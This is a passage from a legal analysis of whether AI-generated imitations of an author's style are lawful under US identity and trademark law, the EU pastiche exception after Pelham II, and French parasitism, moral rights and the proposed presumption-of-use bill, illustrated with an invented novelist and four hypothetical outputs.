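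A prose style is more like Sinatra's arrangement than Midler's voice, because readers know it only from fixed texts, which are what copyright covers. If Pallister asked a state court to stop others from using her sentence rhythm, she would be seeking a copyright-like right in something that copyright lets anyone use, and a judge would have good grounds to refuse. A claim over her name should be more likely to succeed, because a name is not a work of authorship and the right to control one's identity differs in kind from the right to copy a text.

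### Midjourney's list of artists

The main US case testing these claims against an AI developer involves images. A group of artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023 and later added Runway. One of their claims was that the companies had violated their right of publicity by using their names to promote products that made images in their styles. Judge Orrick dismissed that claim in October 2023, as the law firm Fenwick reported, but let the artists try again. Five of them replaced it with Lanham Act claims against Midjourney.

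The artists point to a spreadsheet of 4,700 artists that Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, posted on Discord, the chat platform where people used the image generator. He called it "our style list". They also say that Midjourney's public "showcase" displayed images that users had made by putting artists' names in their prompts. They argue that the list and the showcase could lead a buyer to conclude that they had approved the product.

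Midjourney answered that nothing about the list was false, and that Holz had said the names came from Wikipedia and the card game Magic: The Gathering. According to The Fashion Law's *Artists v. AI*, the companies also argued that offering an artist's name as a prompt is not a claim that the artist endorses anything. In August 2024 Orrick let the false endorsement claim go ahead, saying that whether a reasonably careful consumer would be misled was a question to decide on evidence.

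Orrick also allowed a claim for trade dress, the overall look by which buyers recognise whose product it is. The artists alleged that CLIP, a model that connects words with images, worked as a database of each artist's look. They described some of these looks fairly specifically, such as Sarah Andersen's simple black-and-white cartoons, best known for a young woman with big eyes and a striped shirt. Other descriptions were vague, such as "lavish fantasy scenes rendered in a classical painting style" for Grzegorz Rutkowski. Orrick accepted that the artists had no protection over simple cartoons or gritty fantasy paintings in general, but he thought the descriptions were enough when combined with the sample images, the alleged workings of CLIP and Midjourney's use of the artists' names.

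Judge Orrick left open whether style can be trade dress, postponing the question until he had a full record. On a motion to dismiss, he had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true. In a footnote, he acknowledged a leading treatise, which says that courts have "almost uniformly said no" to trademark protection for an artist's style. A novelist would have an even harder time claiming trade dress, because it cannot be functional, and a sentence rhythm that builds dread arguably serves a function in the book.

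The Lanham Act claims against Midjourney are still pending, alongside copyright claims against all four companies. On September 28, 2026, Judge Orrick moved the hearing at which he could resolve these claims to September 29, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). There is no trial date.

### Grammarly's "Expert Review"

Midjourney published names in a spreadsheet, whereas Grammarly displayed them beside its customers' sentences. From August 2025, paying subscribers could submit a draft to a feature named "Expert Review", which displayed the message "Applying ideas from" a named writer and attached comments under that name. One comment, under the name of the investigative journalist Julia Angwin, was "Lead with personal stake". Clicking on it produced a longer suggestion, labelled as inspired by her, and an example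 to insert in the draft. The other "experts" included Stephen King and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson.

Angwin found out from a report the journalist Casey Newton published on March 9, 2026. Two days later she sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman Platform, in federal court in New York, on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name the feature had used without consent. Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting 'Expert' Feedback* (2026) describes her allegations the same way, and Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* adds that none of the people listed appear to have given permission.

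The company at first defended the feature, saying it referred to the experts for educational purposes only and because their published work was publicly available, according to thehuman2ai's *Grammarly faces class action over AI expert review feature* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, then said Superhuman would disable Expert Review and "reimagine" it to give the experts more control, according to Claim Depot. Gizmodo reported that the company withdrew the feature on the day Angwin sued. No ruling on the merits appears to have followed, so her account of how the feature worked remains an allegation.

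Three of Angwin's four claims are for the use of names and identities under California and New York law, and the fourth is for unjust enrichment. She sensibly does not sue for copyright infringement or false endorsement. A short editing tip copies nothing she wrote, and Superhuman could cite the words "inspired by" to argue that users were not confused about whether she endorsed it. Those words are a much weaker defense against a claim that depends on whether she consented.

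Angwin also objects that Grammarly analysed her published work to guess what advice she would give, and may have guessed wrong. This is close to a complaint about imitation, but the lawsuit does not depend on it. If Grammarly had sold the same comments under the label "an investigative editor" instead of her name, her claims under the two statutes would have almost no basis. Her unjust enrichment claim is also vulnerable. Orrick dismissed the artists' unjust enrichment claim in *Andersen* because copyright law preempted it, though Angwin's claim is about names rather than copied works.

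Other plaintiffs are testing claims that rely less on names. According to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*, the singer Jason Isbell and several other musicians have filed a proposed class action in Massachusetts accusing Suno, which makes an AI music generator, of exploiting musicians' identifying attributes. *Midler* is at least a useful precedent for claims about a singing voice, but novelists have no comparable precedent.

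### A prompt, an advertisement and a book cover

A user who types "in the style of Ruth Pallister" uses her name as an instruction. The user is not selling or advertising anything, and nobody else sees the name, so neither claim applies. Pallister could try suing the developer instead, arguing that a paid product that responds to her name uses it commercially. California's statute covers use of a name "on or in products", but the developer has not shown her name to anyone, and the person who typed it knows that a machine wrote the answer. *Andersen* does not settle this point, because the artists there can also rely on the list and the showcase. For now, identity law gives a developer little reason to refuse the request itself.

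The developer has good reason to keep Ruth Pallister's name out of its marketing, because a button marked "Write like Ruth Pallister" uses her name to sell the product. The developer would probably argue nominative use, meaning that it used her name to refer to her without suggesting that she approves. In *Smith v. Chanel* (1968), the Ninth Circuit allowed a seller to say truthfully that its product copied an unprotected one, and to name the original's maker. Since Pallister's style is free to copy, "can imitate Ruth Pallister" might be accurate. Orrick distinguished *Smith* because the artists had alleged confusion about sponsorship, and said that whether Midjourney's promotion was misleading or truthful would depend on the evidence. Even proving the promotion truthful would not defeat a publicity claim, because a true statement can still exploit a name without consent.

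The First Amendment matters most when the name is on a book. Under *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), the Lanham Act applies to a name used in an expressive work only if the name has no artistic relevance to the work or explicitly misleads people about its source or content. This test can protect a novel in which somebody stalks Ruth Pallister, or a parody with her name in the title, but not a seller who prints "by Ruth Pallister" on output B. The Supreme Court narrowed the test in *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023), holding that it does not apply when a seller uses someone else's mark as a brand for its own goods.

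"A ghost story in the manner of Ruth Pallister", printed under another writer's name, is harder to judge. The description is honest, and reviewers often use such phrases. But a cover with "Ruth Pallister" in huge letters and "in the manner of" in tiny ones could mislead shoppers, and the likely defendant would be the seller, who chose the cover. A jury could then treat a close imitation of her style as evidence that buyers would think the book was hers, as in Waits's false endorsement claim.

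## When does EU law allow a pastiche?

In everyday speech, a pastiche is a piece of writing in someone else's style. EU copyright law has an exception for pastiche, in Article 5(3)(k) of Directive 2001/29, which matters only when an imitation of style also copies protected expression, such as the author's wording or a detailed plot.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, first defined the pastiche exception in April 2026, in a case over two seconds of recorded rhythm.

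### Infringement comes first

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest April 2026*, only the use of elements that copyright protects, "individually or in combination", can require permission. A judge therefore has to look for protected expression before considering pastiche.

Under EU law, those elements are the ones that reflect the author's free and creative choices. The Court explained how to test for infringement in *Mio and konektra*, two joined furniture disputes decided on December 4, 2025. According to IPPT's *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement* (2025), a court must decide whether the work's creative elements reappear recognisably in the later one. It does not matter whether the two make the same overall impression, or how original the first one is. XLNC's *CJEU judgment in Mio & Konektra about copyright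 protection* adds that taking even a small part can infringe if that part reflects the author's own creation. Following the same trend or artistic movement is not enough to infringe.

This test should make claims about style harder to win than in the United States, where two works' "total concept and feel" can sway a jury. A court in the EU has to identify the creative elements that the later work repeats. Ruth Pallister, the invented novelist, could not win against output B, the story about the night mechanic, by showing that it feels like one of hers. She would have a better claim if the chatbot had reused one of her more striking comparisons, even in an otherwise new story.

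### Two seconds of "Metall auf Metall"

The German electronic band Kraftwerk released "Metall auf Metall" in 1977. Twenty years later, the producers of Sabrina Setlur's song "Nur mir" copied about two seconds of its rhythm and looped them under the song. The dispute between Kraftwerk and the producer Moses Pelham began in 1999. Klassen-Rock (2026), in *Metall auf Metall*, counts five proceedings before Germany's Federal Court of Justice, one before the Federal Constitutional Court and two before the Court of Justice of the EU.

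Kraftwerk's founders relied partly on their right as producers of the recording, which protects the investment in it and does not require originality. In *Pelham I* (2019), the Court of Justice held that even a short sample infringes this right unless listeners can no longer recognise it, as Lacourt (2026) recounts in *CJEU*. The quotation exception did not help Pelham, because it requires a dialogue with the quoted work. He also could not rely on a German rule that allowed "free use" of a work to create a sufficiently different new one, because member states may not add exceptions to the directive's list.

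Pelham got another chance when Germany brought in the directive's pastiche exception on June 7, 2021. An appeal court in Hamburg held that "Nur mir" was lawful from that date, and Kraftwerk appealed. The Federal Court of Justice then sent the Court of Justice two questions:

1. Does "pastiche" cover any artistic engagement with an existing work, even without humour, imitation of style or tribute?
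2. Must the user intend to make a pastiche, or is it enough that someone who knows the existing work can recognise one?

Before the Court rules on a case like this, one of its Advocates General usually gives an independent opinion, which the judges can reject. Emiliou (2025), in *CJEU Case C-590/23 / Opinion*, proposed defining pastiche fairly narrowly, as an artistic creation that adopts the distinctive "aesthetic language" of an existing work, differs noticeably from it and is meant to be recognised as an imitation. Verfassungsblog (2025) pointed out that samples like Pelham's would not qualify, because they do not imitate a style.

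### The Court's definition

The directive does not define "pastiche", and dictionaries disagree about it, as a comparison by the law firm Garrigues shows. The Cambridge Dictionary describes a work that intentionally copies someone's style, while the German Duden has a related entry for pictures in a famous artist's manner, some painted to deceive. The Court therefore relied mainly on the exception's context and purpose.

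Article 5(3)(k) lists pastiche next to caricature and parody. In *Deckmyn* (2014), the Court had defined a parody as something that evokes an existing work, differs noticeably from it and expresses humour or mockery. The word "pastiche" would add nothing to "parody" if a pastiche also had to be funny, and it would make the other two words redundant if it covered every creative reuse of a work. The exception is meant to balance authors' property against other people's freedom of expression and artistic freedom, so the Court also declined to read it strictly.

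On April 14, 2026, in *Pelham II*, the Court's Grand Chamber settled on a definition between the two. Andres Guadamuz, who writes on copyright and AI, divides it into four conditions in TechnoLlama's *Pastiche or cliche*, and a defendant has to meet them all:

1. The new work evokes one or more existing works.
2. It is noticeably different from them.
3. It uses some of their characteristic elements that copyright protects.
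4. It uses those elements to engage with the existing works in an artistic or creative dialogue that people can recognise as one.

The dialogue can be an open imitation of style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement. The Court listed these after the words "in particular", so other forms may count too. Spanish courts had mostly required a joke, according to Garrigues, but can no longer do so.

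A pastiche must imitate openly. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for 'pastiche'* (2026), the pastiche exception does not cover plagiarism or "concealed imitations". A writer who borrows Pallister's plot and hopes nobody will notice therefore cannot rely on it.

On the second question, the Court held that intent doesn't matter. It is enough that a person who knows the existing work can recognise the new one as a pastiche. The Court did not say how much this imaginary person knows. *The Person Familiar with the Existing Work (PFEW) in Pelham II* (Quintais and Jütte, 2026) suggests a non-expert who knows the work, its author and its genre well enough to pick out the characteristic elements, and who also knows how people make pastiches. For *The Ferry Register*, that could be a regular reader of ghost stories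 who has read the book.

Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue* points out that, under this definition, every parody is also a pastiche if humorous engagement is a form of dialogue. The Court wanted to avoid that kind of redundancy, but it doesn't harm defendants, who can rely on either exception. The article's more serious objection is that "dialogue" is so open-ended that sampling artists can't predict how a national court will interpret it, so they will often have to keep paying for licences.

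Two German decisions have since partly clarified what "pastiche" means. *Volltext BGH liegt vor* (Beckmann, 2026) reports that on September 3, 2026, the Federal Court of Justice ruled that the sample in "Nur mir" was a lawful pastiche. When it referred the case, the court had noted the Hamburg court's finding that the song engages artistically with the Kraftwerk rhythm in a different genre, and that listeners can still recognise the rhythm at its slower tempo. It was enough that Pelham used a recognisable fragment in a new musical setting, and he did not have to mock Kraftwerk or comment on the band in the lyrics.

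A Frankfurt appeal court was stricter in early October 2026. A lyricist had sued because a passage from her song "(M)eine Geschichte" appeared in someone else's song. The court granted an injunction in fast-track proceedings and found that the later song obviously lacked any artistic dialogue with hers, according to Schlinger (2026), in *OLG Frankfurt setzt sich in Urteil mit Pastiche-Schranke auseinander*. The report relies largely on the lyricist's own lawyers, who call the ruling a landmark. Still, the ruling suggests that moving someone's words into a new song is not automatically a pastiche. The AI music generator Suno had produced the music for the lyricist's song, but the court held that her lyrics were still protected.

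### The style of a single work

The Court listed imitation of style as a form of dialogue, which is odd because style alone needs no exception. Before the judgment, the European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, told the Court that merely imitating an artistic style cannot be pastiche. IPKat's *ECS's Opinion on Pelham II and its potential implications for AI-generated pastiches* (2025) connects that view to the idea–expression distinction. The Court was most likely thinking of works that imitate a style and also borrow protected expression. If a story imitates Pallister's style and also borrows her ferry and her widow, the exception may excuse the borrowing.

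Most styles are ideas and so free to imitate, but Emiliou had suggested that this might not be so when somebody "imitates closely the style of a single work", because the borrowed elements, though stylistic, "could still be regarded as original, especially when combined". The Court did not address this suggestion. Eleonora Rosati notes in IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* that the Court said nothing specific about imitating style, only that the exception concerns protected elements.

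Emiliou's remark makes most sense for a book with a language of its own. The narrator of Anthony Burgess's *A Clockwork Orange* speaks a slang that Burgess largely made up, and a new story in the same slang would reuse dozens of his invented words. A court could reasonably find that those words are creative elements and that they are recognisable in the new story.

The remark is harder to apply to Pallister, whose traits run through nine novels. She could pick *The Ferry Register* and argue that its combination of short sentences, kitchen nouns and laundry-like ghosts is original. The Court's phrase "individually or in combination" allows that argument, but the combination still looks more like a technique than like the wording of a book. An Advocate General's opinion also doesn't bind any court.

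Even if a court accepted the argument, she might gain little. Output B would then use protected elements and need the pastiche exception, but the Court's first example of dialogue is openly imitating a style. If a court treated more of her style as protected, her imitators would rely more on the exception.

### The four ghost stories

Output A, the generic ghost story, takes nothing from Pallister's books, so it doesn't need the pastiche exception. Output B takes only her style, so it doesn't need the exception either, unless a court reads Emiliou's remark broadly enough to cover style. Most readers would call B a pastiche, but it probably fails the third legal condition.

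Output C needs the pastiche exception because it retells the detailed plot of *The Ferry Register*. It clearly evokes the book and uses its characteristic elements. It is doubtful that it is noticeably different from the book, since only the sentences have changed. It most clearly fails the requirement of dialogue with the book, because it keeps the whole story, adds nothing, and has no evident purpose except to provide the same story again. Emiliou observed that the EU's exceptions never allow someone to take protected material merely for its aesthetic value.

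A different version of C, told by the drowned husband, could succeed. He signs the register every Friday because he wants Agnes to admit that she let him drown, and he watches her burn the evidence. This version still takes characters and several scenes from *The Ferry Register*, but it challenges the original's sympathy for the widow. A reader of the original would see that at once, and the defendant would have a real argument on all four conditions.

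Output D reproduces whole passages of the novel, so it almost certainly infringes and is not a pastiche. Word-for-word copying does not rule out the exception, since Pelham copied a recording exactly. But he took two seconds and built a different song over them, whereas D is mostly copied text. Guadamuz says of this kind of output that "memorisation is not dialogue", meaning that a model which repeats its training text is only copying. A story that openly reused one well-known line from *The Ferry Register* in a comic scene at a council office would be much closer to what Pelham did.

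### When a machine writes the story

None of these rulings decides whether the output of an AI model can be a pastiche. Guadamuz thinks much of it can. Since *Pelham II*, nobody has to prove intent, which addresses the usual objection to applying such exceptions to machines, that a model does not intend to pay tribute to anyone or make fun of them. Guadamuz suggests that if somebody must be in dialogue with the original, it can be the user, who chooses the source and invokes it for their own purpose.

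His examples show how easily this argument shifts from style to protected expression. One is a llama in the style of Gustav Klimt. Klimt died in 1918 and his pictures are out of copyright, so nobody needs an exception to imitate them. A better example is Superman as Caspar David Friedrich might have painted him, because Superman is a protected character and the picture sets him in an unexpected tradition.

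Migliore (2026), in *From Sampling to Generative AI*, also thinks some AI outputs can qualify as pastiche. Migliore's example is the images that ChatGPT users made in 2025 in the look of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Migliore accepts that anyone may use the look itself. The pastiche exception would matter for images that also contained recognisable protected elements of the films.

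*The pastiche exception in copyright law* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, is more sceptical. It predicts that courts will look closely at what the user contributed through prompts, revisions and editing. Someone who asks for a text "in the style of" an author and publishes the first plausible result may struggle to show a creative dialogue with the source.

That prediction is hard to reconcile with the Court's objective test. A reader cannot tell from a story whether the user typed one line or spent a week revising, and two identical texts should get the same legal result. But effort probably matters indirectly, because a user who had thought about *The Ferry Register* might well ask for the drowned husband's version, which a one-line request is unlikely to produce.

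An author could also argue that a text is not a pastiche if no person made free choices in producing it. The Court's definition refers to "creations", and EU copyright law usually connects creation with a person's free choices. The Court did not discuss this argument, and Guadamuz's idea of treating the user as the author would answer it only where the user made some real choices.

A separate problem arises when the user doesn't know the work that the output imitates. Suppose someone who has never heard of Pallister asks for a ghost story about a ferry and gets output C. Migliore points out that a prompt can lead to an engagement with a protected work that the user neither intended nor knows about, and that the Court did not say from whose perspective, or at what stage, to judge whether the pastiche is recognisable. The simplest answer is to stick to the Court's wording and ask what an informed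 observer, here a person who knows *The Ferry Register*, would see, whatever the user knew. That person would immediately recognise the novel in output C, but C would look like an unacknowledged copy rather than a dialogue with the novel.

Saying openly where the story comes from should therefore help a defendant in the EU. A subtitle such as "after *The Ferry Register*" shows readers that the borrowing is deliberate, but it doesn't create a dialogue with the original if the story only copies it. In a British case about a dining show based on the television comedy *Only Fools and Horses*, the judge rejected a pastiche defence because the show reproduced the characters, backstories and catchphrases to make the audience feel they were meeting the originals. The law firm Mishcon de Reya concludes that calling something a tribute is not enough. British courts don't have to follow *Pelham II*,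 but the UK's pastiche exception comes from the same directive, and both the firm and Guadamuz expect the ruling to influence British courts.

### Stories that replace the original

A story that meets all four conditions may still fail the three-step test, which Article 5(5) of the directive applies to every exception on the list. For AI outputs, the main question will probably be whether they conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm its author.

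According to Emiliou, some of those who made submissions in *Pelham II* argued that "pastiche" should cover almost any creative reuse, from remixes to memes, and that judges should then use the test to decide which uses to allow. They would weigh how much the user had copied and added, whether the use was commercial, and whether it might replace the original. The Court rejected the broad definition and did not mention the test. Rosati thinks the Court set limits implicitly by requiring an objective justification for the use. Guadamuz and Migliore both warn against concluding from the Court's silence that the test no longer applies. They are surely right, because the test is in an article of a directive, which the Court cannot repeal by not mentioning it.

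Migliore expects the three-step test to become the main limit on AI pastiches. A model can produce many of them at very little cost, and some may compete with the works they borrow from. A human parodist who spends a year on one book can do much less damage. If courts consider the combined effect of a model's pastiches, the exception could be much narrower for a commercial AI service than for a novelist who writes one pastiche.

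It isn't clear that they would count the outputs together. A single reader who asks for the drowned husband's version and keeps it on a laptop hardly affects Pallister's income. But if a company sold thousands of such retellings, they could replace a sequel she had planned or licensed, and sequels and adaptations are a normal way to exploit a novel. In the dining show case, a rough parallel under the UK's own fairness test, the judge said the show would have failed even as a pastiche, partly because it competed with licensed stage versions of the comedy.

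Whatever courts decide about that, the three-step test cannot stop imitation of style alone, because it limits exceptions and output B doesn't rely on one. Ten thousand stories like B might draw more readers away from Pallister than one copy of output C, but a court won't consider whether they harm her market if none of them copies protected expression.

She might then turn to unfair competition law, which in Germany can forbid some imitations of a competitor's goods. The Federal Court of Justice largely ruled out such claims against pastiches in its September ruling. According to the official headnotes that Beckmann reproduces, such a claim is normally unavailable when copyright law permits the copying, because the two bodies of law would otherwise contradict each other. The headnote covers copying that an exception allows, and does not mention imitations like B that never needed one. But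 it would be strange if a writer who took only Pallister's style were worse off than one who also took her plot.

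## How does French law treat imitation of an author's manner?

French copyright law, like US and EU law, lets anyone imitate an author's manner. But a French author can sue for parasitism or breach of moral rights, and may win either claim without proving copyright infringement. A bill before the French parliament would let authors use stylistic resemblance as evidence that an AI developer had used their books.

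### Writing "à la manière de"

French writers have long published imitations under the label "à la manière de", meaning "in the manner of". Paul Reboux and Charles Müller made the genre popular with a 1908 collection of that title, which imitated both dead authors and living ones, such as the playwright Maurice Maeterlinck. That same year, Marcel Proust wrote a series of pastiches for *Le Figaro* about Henri Lemoine, a swindler who claimed he could make diamonds. Proust told the same story as Balzac, Flaubert and others might have told it, so readers could attribute the differences to manner.

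The genre's conventions are that readers know who really wrote the piece and enjoy recognising the target, and that the imitator usually exaggerates the target's habits. If someone published output B, the story about the night mechanic, as "à la manière de Ruth Pallister", it would fit this tradition fairly well, but publishing it with only her name on the cover would be forgery.

### Wrapped objects and a blue bicycle

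The artist Christo, known for wrapping buildings and bridges in fabric, tested whether French copyright covers an artist's manner. In March 1986, the Paris Court of Appeal protected his wrapping of the Pont Neuf against people who wanted to sell pictures of it. He then sued over advertising that showed other wrapped objects, and lost. On May 26, 1987, the Paris court of first instance held that copyright protects specific, identifiable creations, not a whole family of forms that resemble each other only because they come from the same style or process.

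The leading dispute about novels concerned plot. Régine Deforges's *La Bicyclette bleue* (1981) moves the opening situation of Margaret Mitchell's *Gone with the Wind* to a vineyard near Bordeaux during the Second World War. Its headstrong heroine loves a man who marries someone gentler, while a cynical adventurer pursues her. Mitchell's estate sued, and in December 1989 the Paris court of first instance found infringement and awarded two million francs. The Paris Court of Appeal reversed the decision in November 1990.

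In February 1992 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, set aside the appeal ruling. It said the judges should have asked whether the scenes and dialogue were so alike, in composition or expression, that Deforges had reproduced or adapted the original features of Mitchell's. The Versailles Court of Appeal made that comparison and ruled for Deforges in December 1993.

The courts compared episodes and characters, so Deforges was at risk even if she didn't sound like Mitchell. Output C, which retells *The Ferry Register* scene by scene, is harder to defend than her novel because it keeps the whole sequence and the ending. Output B borrows no episodes, and Christo's defeat suggests that a French court would treat Pallister's sentence rhythm and damp ghosts as an unprotectable process.

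### The laws of the genre

Someone who does copy protected expression may have a defence under Article L.122-5, 4° of the Intellectual Property Code. Once an author has made a work public, she cannot forbid "parody, pastiche and caricature, having regard to the laws of the genre". The code does not define those laws (*les lois du genre*), so judges have worked them out case by case. They have mainly required that the public not confuse the new work with the original and that the imitator not intend to harm the author. They have usually expected humour too.

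In 1988, for example, the Cour de cassation allowed the impressionist Thierry Le Luron to turn Charles Trenet's song "Douce France" into "Douces transes". Listeners could recognise Trenet's song at once without mistaking the parody for it. The rule about harm does not require an imitator to be polite, either. *Peut-on rire de tout*, an academic paper on the limits of humour, cites a lawyer's remark that judges are not arbiters of good taste.

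French courts must now read this exception in line with *Pelham II*, which requires a pastiche to engage in a recognisable artistic dialogue with the original but not to be humorous. The rule against confusion still largely applies, because the Court of Justice excluded concealed imitations. The rule about intent to harm is harder to keep for pastiche, because the Court's test is objective and has no such condition. But the directive leaves moral rights to national law, so a French author could still object to some kinds of harm on that basis.

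*Pelham II* also casts doubt on part of the Paris Court of Appeal's February 2021 decision on Jeff Koons's sculpture "Fait d'hiver", which reproduced a 1985 advertising photograph. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Derivative works*, the court rejected Koons's parody defence partly because the public at a 2014 exhibition would no longer have recognised the advertisement. The Court of Justice now asks what a person who knows the earlier work would recognise, so an imitator should not lose just because the original is obscure.

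### Tintin in Hopper's paintings

The painter Xavier Marabout put Tintin, the boy reporter created by the Belgian cartoonist Hergé, into scenes based on Edward Hopper's paintings, often with a pin-up. According to The IPKat (2024), the paintings raise questions about Tintin's love life, and Marabout had exhibited and sold them since 2014. Hergé's widow and the company that owns the rights sued him for infringement and parasitism.

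Marabout won at first, when the court in Rennes accepted his parody defence on May 10, 2021. *L'usage transformatif de Tintin "validé" au titre de l'exception de parodie* (Mouron, 2021) describes the judgment as approving a transformative use of the character. The court also awarded Marabout €10,000 because the company had disparaged him, according to Artnet News' *French Court Rules Against Artist in Legal Battle Over Tintin Parodies*.

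The Rennes Court of Appeal reversed the result on June 4, 2024. The Dutch case note *Misbruik van parodie?* (2024) reports that the court refused the parody exception because the paintings did not respect the laws of the genre. According to Euronews (2024), Marabout complained that the court had condemned him for humour that was "more intellectual than grotesque" and said he was considering an appeal to the Cour de cassation.

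Marabout's defence would probably be stronger today. A court could find that putting the innocent Tintin into Hopper's lonely rooms is a visible artistic dialogue with Hergé, even if the paintings aren't funny. It would still have to apply the three-step test, and the fact that Marabout was selling the paintings could count against him.

The case over Marabout's Tintin paintings is weak support for anyone who wants to own a style. Hergé's side sued because Marabout had painted Tintin, a protected character, not because he had imitated Hopper's manner. The nearest equivalent in prose would be a story about Pallister's ferry-keeper, Agnes Toll, written in another novelist's manner, where the legal problem would be the use of Agnes.

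### Parasitism

Parasitism is a form of the general civil wrong in Article 1240 of the Civil Code, which makes people pay for damage they cause through fault. The Cour de cassation defines it as following in another's wake in order to profit unduly from their efforts, know-how, reputation or investment. The claimant does not have to show that customers were confused, and she can sue even if a court has found that she has no copyright in what the defendant took. In the United States, preemption makes such claims much harder.

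The defendant does not have to be a competitor either. Larrieu (2024), reviewing a year of decisions, notes that courts can hold a purely political association liable, and that France's national research centre has won compensation for parasitism. He mentions a 2010 Paris judgment against an academic who plagiarised a scientific book. A parasitism claim can therefore protect writing, though in that case the defendant had taken more than the author's manner.

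The Cour de cassation set out the elements of parasitism in two rulings on June 26, 2024. A claimant must identify an individual economic value that belongs to her and show that the defendant meant to take advantage of it. In the first case, the furniture chain Maisons du Monde sued the supermarket group Auchan for selling crockery with a design similar to its picture of old-fashioned advertisements, and lost. The court said that a product's long life and commercial success do not prove such a value, and that using a competitor's concept is not parasitic in itself because anyone may use an idea.

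In the second case, the sports retailer Decathlon won against sellers of a full-face snorkelling mask that resembled its own. Decathlon could show what it had spent on designing and advertising the mask, and its rivals had benefited from that spending without taking comparable risks.

Suppose a French publisher sells output B. Pallister could easily show an intention to follow her if someone typed her name into the prompt, but she would struggle to identify the economic value. She could point to the longevity and success of her nine novels, but longevity and success were not enough for Maisons du Monde, and a judge could call her manner a concept. She could also show years of work on her prose, but so could nearly every novelist, and a court that accepted this as enough would create a right over style through the general law of fault.

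Pallister's claim would be much stronger if the publisher had also copied her covers, timed the release to coincide with her new novel and advertised the book to "everyone waiting for the next Pallister". The publisher would then be exploiting a reputation that she and her own publisher had paid to build. A reader who generates B at home and keeps it gains no commercial advantage, so a claim against that reader would almost certainly fail. A chatbot company does profit from its service, but Pallister would have to separate the value of her manner from the value of everything else the model can do.

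### Moral rights

Article L.121-1 of the Intellectual Property Code gives an author a right to respect for her name, authorship and work. The right lasts forever, and she cannot sell it or give it up. It therefore stays with Pallister even if she has sold all her copyrights, and passes to her heirs when she dies.

Respect for the work means that nobody may distort it. Output B changes no sentence of Pallister's novels and borrows none of her characters, so it is hard to see which work it distorts. Victor Hugo's heirs sued over two modern sequels to *Les Misérables*, and in 2007 the Cour de cassation held that they could not forbid a sequel unless a judge found that it actually harmed the novel or Hugo's name. If a sequel that reuses an author's characters can be lawful, writing about new characters in Pallister's rhythm should be safe.

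Maurel (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*, quotes the law professor Alexandra Bensamoun, who asked whether AI outputs that imitate an artist's *patte*, or personal touch, might violate the artist's moral right. Her question came up in a discussion of whether training on protected works is lawful. Treating such imitation as a violation would greatly extend the moral right, which protects the bond between authors and the works they made.

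Pallister has a much stronger claim if a seller falsely names her as the author of output B. Her moral rights are a slightly awkward basis for that claim, because they attach to her own works and B is not one of them. But she can also rely on her right to her name and on the general law of fault, and a judge need not decide whether her style is protected. A French law of 1895 made it a crime to put a false name on a painting, sculpture, drawing, engraving or piece of music, but it did not cover books.

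The claim fails if the seller is honest about who wrote the work. Reboux and Müller put their own names on their book and named inside it the writers they imitated, so nobody could have thought that Maeterlinck had written the chapter imitating him.

### A presumption based on style

On December 12, 2025, a cross-party group of senators introduced a bill to help authors prove that AI companies had used their works. Authors who sue today have to prove this themselves, although only the company knows what was in the training data. The Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), the version that the Senate passed on April 8, 2026, would require civil courts to presume that the provider of a model or system had used a protected work if a clue made this plausible. The clue could come from the system's development, deployment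 or output. The provider could rebut the presumption by showing that it had not used the work.

The bill has not become law. A National Assembly committee approved it unchanged on June 2, but the Assembly did not reach it on June 11, as Burnod (2026) reported in *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*. The committee voted for a compromise amendment on November 18, and the next day the far-right National Rally tried to slow the debate with further amendments, according to Burnod's *PPL Darcos* (2026). The Assembly ran out of time that day before voting, Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026) reported. If the Assembly passes an amended version, the Senate will have to consider the bill again. Maurel, who steered the bill through the committee, warned in June that only an unchanged text was likely to pass before parliament stopped work for the 2027 presidential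 election.

Stylistic resemblance could trigger the presumption in the Senate's version. The article does not mention style, but Darcos, Evren and colleagues (2025) explain in *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'exploitation des contenus culturels* that an AI system that writes in an author's style has probably used that author's works. Maurel likewise lists outputs "à la manière de" as a possible trigger. The Conseil d'État, which advises parliament on draft laws, accepts in its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026) that a system's answers can be a clue and that one clue can be enough to trigger the presumption.

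One deputy, whose group supported the bill, objected in committee that a model's imitation of an author's style doesn't prove it was trained on the author's work, because it can learn the style indirectly. The objection is fair for famous authors, since many reviews and imitations of their work are online. It is less convincing for an obscure novelist, because a model that reproduces her rarer habits has fewer other sources for them. Judges could take this into account, because the bill requires only that the clue make use of the work plausible.

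Other deputies wanted a higher threshold. One proposal would have required several serious and consistent clues. *Amendement n°AC6* (Bothorel, 2026) would have required authors to establish several facts together, including that the system could reproduce characteristic elements of the work. The committee rejected both. *Amendement n°AC5* (Ludmann, 2026) would have added a separate rule for style. If an output was close enough to an identifiable author's style to risk confusing the public, the author could ask the provider how it had used her works, and a refusal or sixty days of silence would create a presumption that it had used them. Ludmann stressed that copyright does not protect style and that the amendment would not change this. The committee approved the bill without the amendment.

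Pallister could trigger the presumption with output B and still lose. The Conseil d'État points out that the bill presumes use, not infringement, and at its suggestion the Senate replaced "exploited" with "used". The developer could still rely on the EU exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. The judge would have to decide whether the developer had obtained her novels lawfully, whether she had opted out properly and whether the copying passed the three-step test. If she won, it would be because the developer had used her novels unlawfully, and output B itself would remain lawful.

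The bill could still affect what chatbots write. A developer might refuse requests for a named author's style to avoid giving authors evidence, even though refusing would not change how it had trained the model.

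## What have courts said about style in cases against AI developers?

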